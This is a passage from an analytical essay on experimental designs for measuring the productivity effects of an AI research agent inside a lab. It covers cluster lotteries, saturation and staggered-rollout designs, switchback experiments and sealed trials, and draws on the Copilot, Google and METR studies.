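$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} B_{ij}.$$

If there are many clusters and a coin toss decides whether each one gets the AI tools, the measured gap between treated and control teams is approximately the same sum restricted to pairs of teams in the same cluster. The gap therefore omits spillover between teams in different clusters.

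In the earlier three-lab example, the agent itself adds 20 experiments a month in both the lab with helpful spillover and the lab with harmful spillover. Once everyone has the agent, spillover adds another 30 in the first lab and subtracts 16 in the second.

| Share of spillover that stays inside clusters | Gap, helpful spillover | Gap, harmful spillover |
|---|---|---|
| none | 20 | 20 |
| half | 35 | 12 |
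| 80% | 44 | 7.2 |
| all (gap equals total effect) | 50 | 4 |

Eckles and colleagues prove that clustering can't increase the bias in this setting, but the proof assumes that no team's access harms another team. In a lab, access can harm other teams, and clustering can then increase the bias. Suppose the helpful spillover of 30 stays inside clusters because it consists of habits and local tools, while the harmful spillover of 16 comes from a queue for chips that the whole lab shares. The total effect is $20 + 30 - 16 = 34$. A lottery among single teams gives a gap of 20, which is 14 too low. A lottery among clusters gives a gap of about 50, which is 16 too high, because it captures all of the helpful spillover but almost none of the harmful spillover.

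One possible remedy is to analyze only people whose contacts all lie in their own cluster, as *Journey to the Centre of Cluster* (2026) does. In a lab this would exclude people who maintain shared code or work across several projects, and the agent may affect them differently from others. It would also leave fewer people to compare. Eckles and colleagues simulated networks of 1,000 people and found that a similar restriction reduced bias further, but often lost so much precision that a simple comparison of averages had less error overall. Choosing good clusters before the experiment helped more than changing the analysis afterwards.

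### How large to make the clusters

With larger clusters, fewer links between teams cross cluster boundaries. *Rate-Optimal Cluster-Randomized Designs for Spatial Interference* (2021) finds that large clusters are necessary to reduce bias when interference doesn't stop at a fixed boundary. But larger clusters also leave fewer clusters to randomize, and with only a few, chance can easily assign the agent to those that would have done well anyway.

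*Causal clustering* (Viviano, Lei and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to calculate this trade-off. The worst possible bias depends on the average fraction of a unit's links that leave its cluster. In the better grouping of the six teams above, C and D each have one of their three links leaving the cluster and the other teams have none, so the average is one ninth. If other teams' access can change a team's output by at most 30 experiments, and a separate coin toss decides each cluster's access, the bias is at most $30/9$, or about 3 experiments.

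The variance is roughly proportional to the sum of the squared cluster sizes:

| How 1,200 people are grouped | Sum of squared sizes |
|---|---|
| 24 clusters of 50 | 60,000 |
| 6 clusters of 200 | 240,000 |
| 1 cluster of 700 and 10 of 50 | 515,000 |

The last grouping has eleven clusters but gives a noisier estimate than six equal ones, because the estimate depends so much on whether the largest cluster is assigned to treatment or control. A lab with most of its staff on one big project would have this problem.

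Viviano and colleagues choose the clusters that minimize the worst-case squared error, which combines bias and variance. To use their method, the lab must first estimate how large spillover could be, which is part of what it wants to learn. If spillover is small enough, randomizing individuals gives a lower worst-case error than randomizing clusters. The method also relies on approximations for settings where spillover is small, such as online advertising, where an effect of 0.005 standard deviations can be worthwhile. (A standard deviation measures how much output typically varies from person to person.) Spillover in an AI lab might be larger than the agent's own effect, so the lab should treat the recommended clusters as a rough guide.

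### What clustering costs in precision

People in one cluster share code, managers and deadlines, so their output tends to rise and fall together. If a cluster of fifty has a bad month because a large training run failed, the lab has learned about one failed run, not about fifty people. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect,

$$1 + (n-1)r,$$

where $n$ is the number of people per cluster and $r$ is the correlation between the outputs of two people in the same cluster. Dividing the number of people by the design effect gives the number of independent people who would provide the same information.

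The table applies this to a lab with 1,200 staff, half of them treated. The last column gives the smallest effect that the lab would have an 80% chance of detecting at the 5% significance level. This effect is about $5.6/\sqrt{N}$ standard deviations, where $N$ is the equivalent number of independent people.

| Lottery among | $r$ | Design effect | Equivalent independent people | Smallest detectable effect (standard deviations) |
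|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 individuals | none | 1 | 1,200 | 0.16 |
| 24 clusters of 50 | 0.05 | 3.45 | 348 | 0.30 |
| 24 clusters of 50 | 0.2 | 10.8 | 111 | 0.53 |
| 6 clusters of 200 | 0.05 | 10.95 | 110 | 0.53 |
| 6 clusters of 200 | 0.2 | 40.8 | 29 | 1.03 |

The formula is slightly optimistic for 24 clusters and much too optimistic for six, because with so few clusters the lab can't reliably estimate how much they vary.

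Before the Copilot trial at Microsoft, control developers completed an average of 0.86 pull requests a week, with a standard deviation of 1.49, according to Cui and colleagues. On that measure, an increase of 0.30 standard deviations means 52% more pull requests, and 0.53 means 92% more. Averaging over several months would remove some of the weekly noise, but not the lasting differences between people and between clusters.

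Hiring more people barely helps, because 24 clusters of any size provide no more information than $24/r$ independent people, which is 120 when $r$ is 0.2. A lab can estimate $r$ from last year's records before choosing a design. It may well be high, because cutting the map where links are fewest tends to put people who do the same kind of work in the same cluster.

### When there are only six clusters

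With very few clusters, the lab can replace the usual formulas with a randomization test, which relies only on the lottery. Suppose the lottery gives the agent to three of six clusters, which can happen in 20 ways. If the agent had no effect on anybody, each cluster's output would have been the same whichever three were chosen. So the lab takes the actual outputs, calculates the gap between chosen and unchosen clusters for each of the 20 possible draws, and counts how many of these gaps are at least as large as the real one.

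The best possible result is that the three treated clusters have the three highest outputs. Only one of the 20 possible draws gives such a large positive gap. But the opposite draw gives an equally large negative gap, and a two-sided test counts both, so the p-value is $2/20 = 0.10$. It can't be lower, even if the agent triples output. An unimpressive p-value from six clusters is poor evidence that a tool has little effect, and it shouldn't reassure a lab that needs to know whether it has crossed a safety threshold.

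Eight clusters split four and four can be assigned in 70 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.03. The lab could also stagger the starts, giving the agent to one of the six clusters each month in random order. The 720 possible orders allow much smaller p-values. But the last cluster would start five months after the first and would be exposed to spillover while it waited.

The randomization test remains valid when there is spillover, because its null hypothesis is that the agent affects nobody, and in that case there is no spillover. A small p-value would show that the agent affected somebody, but the estimated difference between treated and control clusters would still be just as biased by links between teams in different clusters.

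### Matching and past output

A lab can recover some precision by making the treated and control clusters more alike. In a matched design, it pairs clusters of similar size, past output and type of work, then randomly assigns the agent to one cluster in each pair. This prevents all the most productive clusters from getting the agent by chance.

Matching also reduces the number of possible draws. Twelve pairs allow 4,096, which is enough. Matching six clusters into three pairs allows only eight, which raises the minimum two-sided p-value from 0.10 to 0.25. With so few clusters, matching may improve the estimate of the effect while making it impossible to get a convincing p-value from a randomization test.

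Adjusting for each cluster's pre-rollout output makes the estimate more precise without removing any draws. If the correlation between the clusters' average output in winter and in spring is $c$, the adjustment removes a fraction $c^2$ of the variance. With a correlation of 0.7 it removes 49%, which lowers the smallest detectable effect in the 24-cluster lab with $r = 0.2$ from 0.53 to 0.38 standard deviations.

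Difference-in-differences also uses past output but subtracts all of it, which leaves $2(1-c)$ of the variance if output has the same variance in both periods. At a correlation of 0.7 that is 60%, slightly worse than the adjustment. If the correlation is below 0.5, subtracting past output makes the estimate noisier than ignoring it. The correlation could easily be that low in a lab where projects change every few months.

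With six clusters, the lab has enough data to adjust for at most one past measure. It should choose that measure before the lottery, because afterward it might be tempted to pick whichever one gives the result it prefers. Neither matching nor adjustment deals with spillover between clusters.

### Trials at three companies

Cui and colleagues describe how Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 electronics manufacturer randomized access to Copilot in trials.

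| | Microsoft | Accenture | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the lottery assigned | 616 developers individually, 1,130 by team | 320 developers individually | 3,054 developers by team, at staggered dates |
| Use by treated developers | 8.5% in the first two weeks, 42.5% after reminders | just over 60% after one to two months | rose steadily as invitations went out, then levelled off |
| Use before permission | 10 control developers | 1 control developer | 24 developers, excluded from the analysis |
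| When everyone had access | April 2023 | December 2023 | after six weeks |
| Effect of using Copilot on completed tasks (standard error) | 27.4% (12.9) | 17.9% (18.7) | 54.0% (42.6) |

After exclusions, the three trials cover 4,867 developers. Their combined estimate is a 26.08% increase in completed tasks (standard error 10.3 percentage points), with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 46%. Much of the imprecision comes from partial use of the tool and from uneven output, since most developers completed no pull requests in most weeks.

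None of the companies built clusters from a map of who affects whom. Microsoft's teams averaged 6.2 people, so about 180 teams took part in the lottery, along with the 616 individuals. That gives far more units than an AI lab could get from clusters of fifty, but it leaves many more links between treated and control developers. At Accenture, a treated developer and a control developer could sit on the same team.

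Cui and colleagues adjust their standard errors for the lotteries among teams, but they do not discuss spillover between treated and control developers. Microsoft assigned Copilot by lottery to whole teams in some cases and to individuals in others, which allows a rough check. If treated developers help their teammates, the effect should look larger where whole teams got Copilot. The paper does not report this comparison, and the results are so noisy that it might not have shown much. The version of Copilot in these trials suggested code as a developer typed, so it probably caused less spillover than an agent that can rewrite shared infrastructure.

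The trials also show how hard it can be to keep an experiment intact inside a company. Accenture abandoned an earlier trial in 2023 after layoffs removed 42% of the participants. Among the 204 who remained, the estimated effect on completed tasks was −39%, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Including that trial lowers the combined estimate to 21%. At Microsoft, the analysis excludes 16 people who moved between organizations. An AI lab might reorganize several times a year, and a few moves between treated and control clusters would create new links between them.

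Managers also have to agree to wait. Cui and colleagues explain that coordinators varied in their ability to persuade managers to postpone access, and that this led the manufacturer to stagger the rollout instead of keeping a lasting control group. Asking fifty people who depend on one another to go without the newest agent is probably harder than asking one team of six.

A 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a PhD student at MIT, appeared to be a closer precedent, but its results cannot be used as evidence of how much AI speeds up research or how well a staged rollout works inside a laboratory. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* described a randomized, staged rollout of an AI tool to teams in the materials laboratory of a US company, which, according to The Decoder, had over 1,000 researchers. After an internal review, MIT stated in *Assuring an accurate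 research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", and it asked for the paper to be withdrawn from public circulation. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom the paper had acknowledged, said that nobody should rely on its findings.

### One repository, one scheduler and one flagship model

This design is hard to use in a frontier AI lab because some of the most important links connect every team to every other. In the earlier example of shared code, the total effect was 50 experiments a month, but the gap between treated and control teams was only 10 when teams were randomized individually. Suppose the lab instead groups its twenty teams into four clusters of five and treats two clusters. Ten teams then have the agent, and all twenty use the improvements those teams make to the shared code, so the gap is still 10.

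Clustering recovers none of the spillover here because the improvements help teams in other clusters just as much as teams in the same one. It can capture only the extra influence that teams have on their own cluster compared with other clusters. Spillover inside clusters always counted towards the gap in the earlier table, but that table assumed many clusters. With four clusters and exactly two treated, a treated cluster has one treated cluster among the other three, while a control cluster has two. Control clusters therefore receive more spillover from outside, and in this example the difference cancels everything that clustering gained. Eckles and colleagues likewise note that some clusterings no longer reduce the bias when an experimenter balances the sizes of the treated and control groups.

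The next flagship model will also reach every cluster, including those without the agent. Because clusters build the model jointly, the lab can't easily tell how much each one improved it. It would have to measure each cluster by something smaller, such as experiments finished, and hope that this tracks progress on the model.

The link through the shared scheduler is easier to cut, because the lab can give each cluster a fixed compute quota before the lottery.

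Ideas can also cross the whole lab within a few conversations. *Randomized Graph Cluster Randomization* (2020) includes data on college social networks. In a network of 762 people at Caltech, the average person and their direct contacts made up 6% of the network. Adding contacts of contacts brought this to 64%, and one more step brought it to 96%. In a network of 6,561 people at the University of Chicago, three steps still reached 87%. Eckles and colleagues note that if people respond to what their contacts did in the previous period, a treatment's effects spread one step further each period. In a lab with weekly meetings, a useful idea has enough time to reach everybody between March and July, though the effect may weaken at each step.

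A lab might also find only about half a dozen sensible clusters, each with a different job. One might train the base model, another might refine it afterward, and others might work on data, infrastructure, evaluation or safety. The cluster that trains the base model may have no similar cluster to be matched with. A single random draw would then decide whether it gets the agent, and comparing its output with the safety cluster's would reveal little about the agent's effect.

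The design is more useful against local spillover. People mostly borrow access and copy habits from colleagues they work with, so treating those colleagues together keeps that influence within the treated cluster and reduces spillover to control clusters. If the remaining spillover between clusters is helpful and no stronger on treated clusters than on control clusters, the difference in outcomes between the two groups should lie between the own effect and the total effect. A lab could report this difference as a lower bound on the total effect, one that includes more of the agent's benefit than a comparison of single teams would. To detect benefits that reach every cluster equally, the lab would have to vary the share of the lab that has the agent.

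## Varying how much of the lab has the tool

A lab that gives the agent to half its teams observes output only at that share. To find out how spillover grows with the share of teams treated, it needs to observe output at several shares. It can treat different shares of teams in different clusters at the same time, or change the share for the whole lab from month to month.

### Different shares in different clusters

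A two-stage saturation design randomly assigns each cluster a treated share, such as 0%, 50% or 100%, then randomly picks which teams in the cluster get the agent. *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (Baird, Bohren and colleagues, 2017) works out what this design can estimate and how much precision it loses.

Take the earlier lab where treated teams get in one another's way but control teams benefit from what they build ($t = 20$, $a = -10$, $b = 30$). If all the spillover stays inside clusters, the lab would see these outputs:

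| Share of the cluster with the agent | Treated teams | Control teams |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 100 |
| 50% | 115 | 115 |
| 100% | 110 | none |

Inside the half-treated clusters, the agent appears to do nothing, because treated and control teams produce the same amount. But control teams there produce 15 more than teams in untreated clusters, and treated teams produce 5 less when the whole cluster has the agent than when half of it does. Both differences are spillover. The total effect, which compares fully treated clusters with untreated ones, is $110 - 100 = 10$.

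Baird and colleagues give deworming as an extreme case. Where worms are common, a treated child soon catches them again and is barely better off than an untreated neighbour, whatever share of children is treated. But treating nearly everybody can still work very well.

### The French job-placement trial

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, used this design to test a French program for graduates who had been looking for work for at least six months. Private agencies gave each graduate a personal caseworker and earned most of their fee only if the graduate found a lasting job and kept it. The worry was displacement, where a graduate with a caseworker might take a job that another graduate would have got.

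Crépon and colleagues randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of eligible graduates to treat (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%), then chose those graduates by lot. The table shows results in percentage points after eight months for graduates who had no job at the start.

| Comparison | Any stable job | Fixed-term contract of at least six months |
|---|---|---|
| Offered the program, against not offered it in the same areas | +2.5 | +2.3 |
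| Not offered it, against graduates in areas without the program | −2.1 | −1.3 |
| Offered it, against graduates in areas without the program | +0.4 | +1.0 |

An ordinary trial would have measured only the gap in the first row, and the program would have looked successful. For stable jobs, most of that gap came from losses among graduates who were not offered help. The net gains in the last row are too small to distinguish from zero. The evidence for displacement is not strong either, since the −2.1 is significant only at the 10% level and the −1.3 is not significant.

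According to J-PAL's *Counseling and Job Placement for Young Graduate Job Seekers in France*, a summary from a research network that promotes randomized trials, the gains among graduates offered help had disappeared after twelve months. In the most competitive job markets, graduates who were not offered help had an employment rate 7.7 percentage points lower than graduates in areas without the program. That fits the idea of a fixed supply of jobs, which is similar to the fixed capacity of a full computing cluster.

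The trial offered the program to five different shares of eligible graduates to learn whether displacement grows as more people get help. It couldn't answer that question, because Crépon and colleagues could not distinguish the effects at 25%, 50% and 75%. Eligible graduates made up only 19% of young job seekers on average, so moving from a 25% share to a 75% share raised the fraction of all young job seekers with an offer by just 9.5 percentage points. Only about a third of those offered the program enrolled, so the fraction who took part rose by about 3 points.

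A lab could dilute its own experiment in the same way. If research teams use a fifth of the chips and product teams use the rest, even a large change in the share of research teams with the agent may barely affect the queue. Some of the harm would also fall on product teams, whose output the experiment doesn't measure. Crépon and colleagues suspected similar losses among job seekers ineligible for the program, but had no data on them.

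### Too few clusters for many shares

The French experiment divided 235 labour markets among five treatment shares. A lab has far fewer clusters, and each added share leaves fewer clusters for the others. The table applies Baird and colleagues' formula to the earlier example of a lab with 24 clusters of 50 people and a correlation of 0.2 between people in the same cluster. The last column shows the smallest effect of treating a whole cluster that the lab would have an 80% chance of detecting.

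| Shares used | Clusters at each share | Smallest detectable effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% and 100% | 12 | 0.53 |
| 0%, 50% and 100% | 8 | 0.65 |
| 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% | about 5 | 0.84 |

If the lab only wants to know how quickly spillover changes with the treated share, Baird and colleagues show that it should use two shares equally far from one half and split the clusters evenly between them. For this lab the best shares are about 11% and 89%, or roughly one and seven treated teams in a cluster of eight. But then no cluster is at 0%, so the lab can't observe what happens without the agent. With only two shares, it also can't tell whether spillover grows in a straight line.

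The bigger problem is that this design, like the simpler cluster lottery, misses spillover through a shared repository, and more clusters would not fix that. This spillover reaches everybody, so the lab would see no difference between control teams in the 0% and 75% clusters and could wrongly conclude that there is no spillover.

### Extending the curve to the whole lab

The lab can capture spillover that reaches everyone by varying over time the share of all its teams that have the tool. It randomly assigns teams to waves and, after each wave, records average output across all teams, treated and control. Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu (2022) prove in *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge* that these averages can identify the total effect before everyone has the tool, even if the lab doesn't know which teams affect which.

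The lab plots average output against the treated share, $s$, and extends the curve to 100%, which requires an assumption about the curve's shape. If each team's access to the agent adds a fixed amount to other teams' output, regardless of which other teams have it, the curve is a straight line. If some effects occur only when two particular teams both have the agent, the curve is quadratic, because a lottery gives the agent to both with a probability of about $s^2$. Effects that require three teams make it cubic, and so on.

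In the simple model of spillover used so far, average output at share $s$ is

$$s(m + t + as) + (1-s)(m + bs) = m + (t+b)s + (a-b)s^2.$$

This is a quadratic, so measurements at three shares are enough to determine it. With shares of 0, 0.25 and 0.5, the estimate of the total effect is always

$$2\,Y_0 - 8\,Y_{0.25} + 6\,Y_{0.5},$$

where $Y_s$ is average output at share $s$. The weights come from fitting a quadratic exactly through the three points and subtracting its value at 0 from its value at 1.

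In the lab with helpful spillover ($t = 20$, $a = b = 30$), average output rises from 100 to 112.5 to 125. The formula gives $2(100) - 8(112.5) + 6(125) = 50$, which is the total effect. The gap between treated and control teams in that lab is only 20.

The formula also works in the lab with spillovers of opposite signs. Average output goes from 100 to 110 to 115, and the formula gives $200 - 880 + 690 = 10$, which is correct. A straight line from the first point to the last would have given 30.

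The trouble is that large weights also multiply errors. If chance moves each average independently by about 2 experiments, it moves the estimate by about 20, because $\sqrt{2^2 + 8^2 + 6^2} \approx 10.2$. More flexible curves are much worse:

| Curve | Shares measured | Noise multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0, 1/2 | 2.8 |
| Quadratic | 0, 1/4, 1/2 | 10 |
| Cubic | 0, 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 62 |

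Cortez and colleagues advise choosing a simpler curve when in doubt, at the risk of bias if the true curve is more complicated. Some true curves have shapes that no simple curve fits. In the earlier queue example, the lab submits 80 jobs a day at first, 86 with a quarter of teams treated and 92 with half. Extending the curve predicts 24 extra jobs for a full rollout, but the cluster has room for only 20. If a lab starts closer to capacity, the prediction could be much further off, and the lab couldn't tell from the early data.

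The proof that the estimate becomes precise in large populations also requires each unit to be affected by only a few others. That assumption may be reasonable for a social network with millions of members, but in a lab of twenty teams, a single infrastructure team may affect all the others. Average output could then jump just because the lottery put that team in the first wave.

### Separating the rollout from everything else

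Cortez and colleagues assume that output changes only because of the rollout and random noise. In an AI lab, it also changes because of new chips, new staff and better methods. Suppose that, in the lab with helpful spillover, these raise average output by 5 experiments at each step. Average output is then 100, 117.5 and 135, and the formula gives 70 instead of 50. Fitting a straight line would also give 70.

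As a remedy, Cortez and colleagues suggest estimating the background change from people who are still at their baseline and subtracting it. This works if the rollout is small enough to leave many of them unaffected. In the lab with helpful spillover, however, control teams rise by 12.5 and then 25, and only 5 and 10 of that is background change. Subtracting their gains from the averages leaves 100, 105 and 110, and the estimate falls to 20. The correction removes all of the spillover along with the background change, so the estimate is just the ordinary gap between treated and control teams.

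An uneven schedule might work better. The lab could give the agent to nobody for two months, then to half the teams for the next two. If background growth were 5 a month and the agent took effect immediately, average output over the four months would be 100, 105, 135 and 140. Output grows by 5 in months when the share of teams with the agent doesn't change, so the rollout accounts for 25 of the jump of 30. Extending a straight line from half the teams to all of them again gives an effect of 50. But improvements to shared code accumulate for as long as any team has the agent, so output would keep rising while the share stayed the same, and the lab would mistake some of that rise for background growth.

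Once every team has the agent, the lab can observe output at a share of 100%. Extrapolating the curve is useful only before then, for instance if the lab wants a warning before it finishes the rollout. Background growth is still a problem after the rollout, as it was when METR compared Anthropic with its own past.

### Matching teams by exposure

A lab can remove background change without removing spillover if some waiting teams are unaffected by the rollout. Tagawa's method for staggered difference-in-differences measures every wave from a date before anyone had the treatment, and sorts teams by how much the rollout reaches them. It does this with an exposure mapping, an idea Tagawa takes from Peter Aronow and Cyrus Samii. The mapping replaces the full list of who has the agent with a few states that are supposed to matter. For example, a team might have the agent or not, and its exposure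 to other teams' agents might be zero, low or high. That makes six states, instead of the 1,048,576 possible lists for twenty teams.

The lab could base the mapping on the exposure scores it calculates from its code records. The mapping can also account for how long ago other teams started using the tool, which matters when code accumulates. Tagawa requires the researcher to choose the mapping before looking at the outcomes.

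Suppose new hardware has raised every team's output by 5 since February. By June, the lab finds these changes:

| Teams | Change since February |
|---|---|
| Treated, high exposure | +40 |
| Waiting, high exposure | +20 |
| Waiting, no exposure | +5 |

Comparing treated teams with waiting teams at the same exposure gives the own effect, $40 - 20 = 20$. Comparing treated teams with unexposed waiting teams gives the whole effect of the rollout so far on the treated teams, $40 - 5 = 35$. The difference of 15 is the spillover they received. The effect of the hardware cancels out of both comparisons. As before, the 35 is less than the 50 that a full rollout would bring.

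The second comparison estimates what would have happened if nobody had the agent, so it requires teams with no exposure to the rollout. To answer a narrower question, such as what would have happened if only the last wave had waited, the lab could use teams with the exposure that the last wave would have had anyway.

Tagawa also assumes parallel trends between treated and waiting teams with the same exposure. A team with no exposure to shared code, shared chips or its colleagues' ideas is probably doing unusual work, so the assumption may well be false for the comparison that matters most. The mapping can also be wrong. If the lab counts only exposure through code, but the "unexposed" teams have gained 10 from ideas they heard in meetings, the estimate of 35 falls to 25.

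Tagawa applies the method to Community Health Centers, clinics that began opening across the United States in 1965. A county counts as exposed if another county within 75 miles has a center. The estimates below are for the fourth year after a center opened, in deaths per 100,000 people aged 50 and over.

| Estimate | Change in deaths |
|---|---|
| Own center | −74 |
| Spillover from other counties' centers | −159 |
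| Both together | −233 |
| Standard difference-in-differences | −75 |

The standard estimate is about a third of the combined effect, which would mean that centers in other counties save twice as many lives as a county's own center. That is surprising. The combined effect comes from a comparison with counties more than 75 miles from any center. If mortality in those remote counties would have followed a different path anyway, the spillover estimate would include that difference. Tagawa adjusts for 14 county characteristics and finds no significant difference in trends beforehand, which makes this less likely but can't rule it out.

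The study used 114 counties with centers and 2,423 that never got one. In Tagawa's simulations with 200 units, intervals that should contain the true effect 95% of the time did so in as few as 86% of runs. A lab that divided twenty teams among six states would be comparing groups of three or four teams.

### Switching the whole lab on and off

A lab can also compare periods instead of teams. In a switchback experiment, everybody has the agent in some periods and nobody has it in others, and coin tosses decide which. Since all the teams are in the same condition at any time, no control team is affected by a treated one. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) gives the example of a ride-hailing company testing a new way to set fares. If only some drivers in a city used it, they would affect the others' earnings, so the company switches the whole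 city between the old and new methods.

The coin tosses also help with background growth. Over many tosses, on and off periods are spread evenly between early and late dates, so growth is no longer tied to the treated share.

The method works if the effects of one period soon wear off. Bojinov and colleagues assume that carryover, the effect of a past period on later output, lasts for a known and limited time. They show that the schedule with the smallest worst-case error uses a fair coin toss to choose the setting about once per carryover length, with a double-length block at the start and end. The analysis counts output only after the setting has stayed the same for long enough, and the time it skips after a switch is called a washout period.

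For fares, carryover lasts an hour or two. If it lasts two hours, a two-week experiment has 166 coin tosses. If a lab's carryover lasted four weeks, a year would allow only 11. A sixteen-week rollout would allow two, and half the time both would land the same way, leaving nothing to compare.

Some of the agent's effects would never wear off. Suppose the agent raises a team's output from 100 to 150, and 30 of that gain comes from improvements to shared code. When the lab withdraws the agent, the code stays:

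| Period | Output |
|---|---|
| Before anyone had the agent | 100 |
| On | 150 |
| Off, after an on period | 130 |

On and off periods differ by only 20, although the total effect is 50, because teams still use the code during off periods. The comparison of teams understated the effect by the same 30 because control teams also used the code.

No washout period is long enough to remove a permanent improvement. The lab could restore February's version of the code in every off period, but it would lose people's work along with the agent's, and newer experiments might not run on it. It also can't make researchers forget what they learned from the agent. Comparing the on periods with February instead of the off periods would give 50, but this before-and-after comparison again includes the effects of new hardware and staff.

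Bojinov and colleagues also assume that future periods don't affect current output, which they say a company can ensure because people don't know the schedule in advance. Secrecy would help less in a lab, because researchers who know only that the agent has an even chance of returning next month still have a reason to postpone tedious work. If each team moved 5 experiments from an off month to an on month, the difference between the two months would rise from 20 experiments to 30.

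Withdrawing the agent also slows research. In the example, every team runs 20 fewer experiments in each off month. Staff would also be likely to resist, since METR had trouble with programmers who refused to work without AI. A lab competing with others would probably not agree to half a year of this.

Another variant gives each cluster its own coin tosses, as in *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025). This produces more tosses in the same number of months but brings back spillover between clusters. *Minimax Optimal Design with Spillover and Carryover Effects* (2025) derives schedules for experiments with both spillover and carryover. Without carryover, its best schedule has a new assignment in every period. With carryover, the schedule can be the same as the one Bojinov and colleagues found for a single unit.

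### Outages

When the agent goes down for everybody, the lab gets an off period without ordering one. Staff don't expect the outage, so they can't postpone work beforehand. If the agent fails for an afternoon and the lab merges half its usual number of changes, the drop seems to show how much the agent contributes.

An afternoon's outage probably shows something narrower than how the lab would work without the agent. People may spend the afternoon in meetings they would have held anyway and catch up the next day, so the lab should look at output over the whole week. Outages may also be more common when demand is high, which makes an ordinary afternoon a poor comparison. The fault that stopped the agent may have stopped experiments too. A researcher who loses a tool without warning will do worse at first than one who has had a month to adjust. Carryover has the opposite effect, because code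 the agent wrote before the outage is still in use.

An outage of a few hours can be long enough to measure effects that disappear quickly, such as congestion on shared chips. If the queue for chips clears within a day of the agent going down, the lab learns how much the agent was adding to it. The lab could also measure this while keeping the agent available, by randomly choosing days when agents may not launch new experiments.

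### What one lab could run

| Design | What it could estimate | Main obstacle in one lab |
|---|---|---|
| Different shares across clusters | Spillover that stays inside clusters | Few clusters, and shared code reaches all of them |
| Extending the curve | Total effect, before the rollout ends | Background growth and amplified noise |
| Matching by exposure | Own effect, and the effect of the rollout so far | No unexposed teams |
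| Switching on and off | Effects that stop when the agent is withdrawn | Code and knowledge persist |

Extending the curve is the easiest method to add to a rollout that is already planned. The lab needs only a lottery for the waves, a fixed measure of output and a pause at each share. The method is also meant to estimate the right quantity, the total effect. But small disturbances cause much larger errors. If background growth adds 1 experiment at each step, the estimate rises by 4, and if chance adds 5 to the last average alone, it rises by 30. Along with the estimate, the lab should publish what it would be under several plausible rates of background growth.

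Exposure records are also easy to keep, and a lab can use them to check whether the more exposed waiting teams gained more than the less exposed ones. Such a difference would be evidence of spillover even if every team had some exposure. A lab with two dozen fairly separate clusters could add a saturation design, giving the tool to 0%, 50% or 100% of each cluster, but a lab with six clusters would learn little from this. Switching the tool on and off is best reserved for studying spillover through shared chips and queues, where the effects fade within days.

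These designs have different weaknesses, so comparing their results can be informative. If the total effect estimated from the curve is 50 but the gap between teams is 20, the remaining 30 could be spillover or background growth unrelated to the agent. Evidence that more exposed teams gained more would favour spillover. If exposure made no difference, the lab still couldn't tell lab-wide spillover from background growth, because both would have reached every team at the same time.

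## Trials sealed off from the rest of the lab

A lab can try to prevent spillover instead of measuring it. Suppose it takes forty researchers away from their teams for two days and sets them all the same task. Each gets a fixed number of chips and a private copy of the code as it stood in February. The lab randomly gives half the new agent and the other half the old model, and nobody discusses the work until everyone has finished. The difference between the two groups' results then estimates the own effect.

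### What each barrier blocks

| Measure | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, private copy of the code | Improvements, bugs and notes from other teams' agents | Whatever was already in the copy |
| Reserved chips | Queues caused by other people's jobs | A reserve too small for the agent to be useful |
| One fixed task | Picking work that suits the agent | Whether the task resembles the lab's real work |
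| No discussion of results | Ideas and habits that spread during the trial | Ideas and habits that people bring with them |
| Random assignment to models | Keen people choosing the new agent | Borrowed access, and people knowing which model they have |

If automatic tests decide when the task is finished, nobody has to wait for a reviewer either.

Habits are the hardest of these to keep out of a trial. By June, researchers in the old-model group may have spent months beside colleagues who use the new agent. The lab could avoid this by running the trial before the rollout starts or by hiring outsiders, but outsiders would not know the lab's code.

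Freezing the code may also fail to block spillover through the model. If the lab trained the new agent on code written after February, the agent might reproduce a fix that another team merged in April, even though the frozen copy doesn't contain it.

The own effect that the trial estimates depends on when the lab copied the code. In the first example, the agent added 3 experiments a week to a team's output when no other team had it, and 4 when every other team did. A trial using February's code would give an estimate close to 3. To estimate the effect of 4, the lab would need code from after the full rollout.

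### One task for everybody

Google ran a trial of this kind in the summer of 2024, with tools that are now far out of date. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google software engineers the same task, adding a service that records messages from an invented product. The engineers started from ten files containing 474 lines of code and finished when all the tests passed. Half had three AI features, which completed code as they typed, adjusted code they pasted in and made edits from written instructions. The other half switched these features off.

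Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, and those without it took 114. After adjusting for differences such as seniority and hours usually spent coding, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI cut the time by 21%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 40% less time to 3% more.

The estimate is imprecise mainly because engineers differ so much. Their times on the task ranged from 4 minutes to 4.5 hours. A trial of 96 people therefore has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the tool cuts the time by about a third. Detecting a tool that makes people 1.8 times as fast would take about 43 participants, compared with about 450 for one that makes them 1.2 times as fast. A sealed trial at least avoids the loss of precision from clustering, because each person works alone.

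Paradis and colleagues also note that real work often has no obvious or definitive solution, and that they had to keep the task under three hours. A short task with a clear finish is easy to time, but much of a research team's work is deciding what to try next.

### Many tasks for each person

Differences between people matter less if everyone works both with and without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a METR study, used this design. Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then each task was randomly assigned, with equal probability, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

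Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Their forecasts were more useful for judging how hard each task was. By chance, the tasks with AI were slightly harder, and without adjusting for difficulty the difference was 34%.

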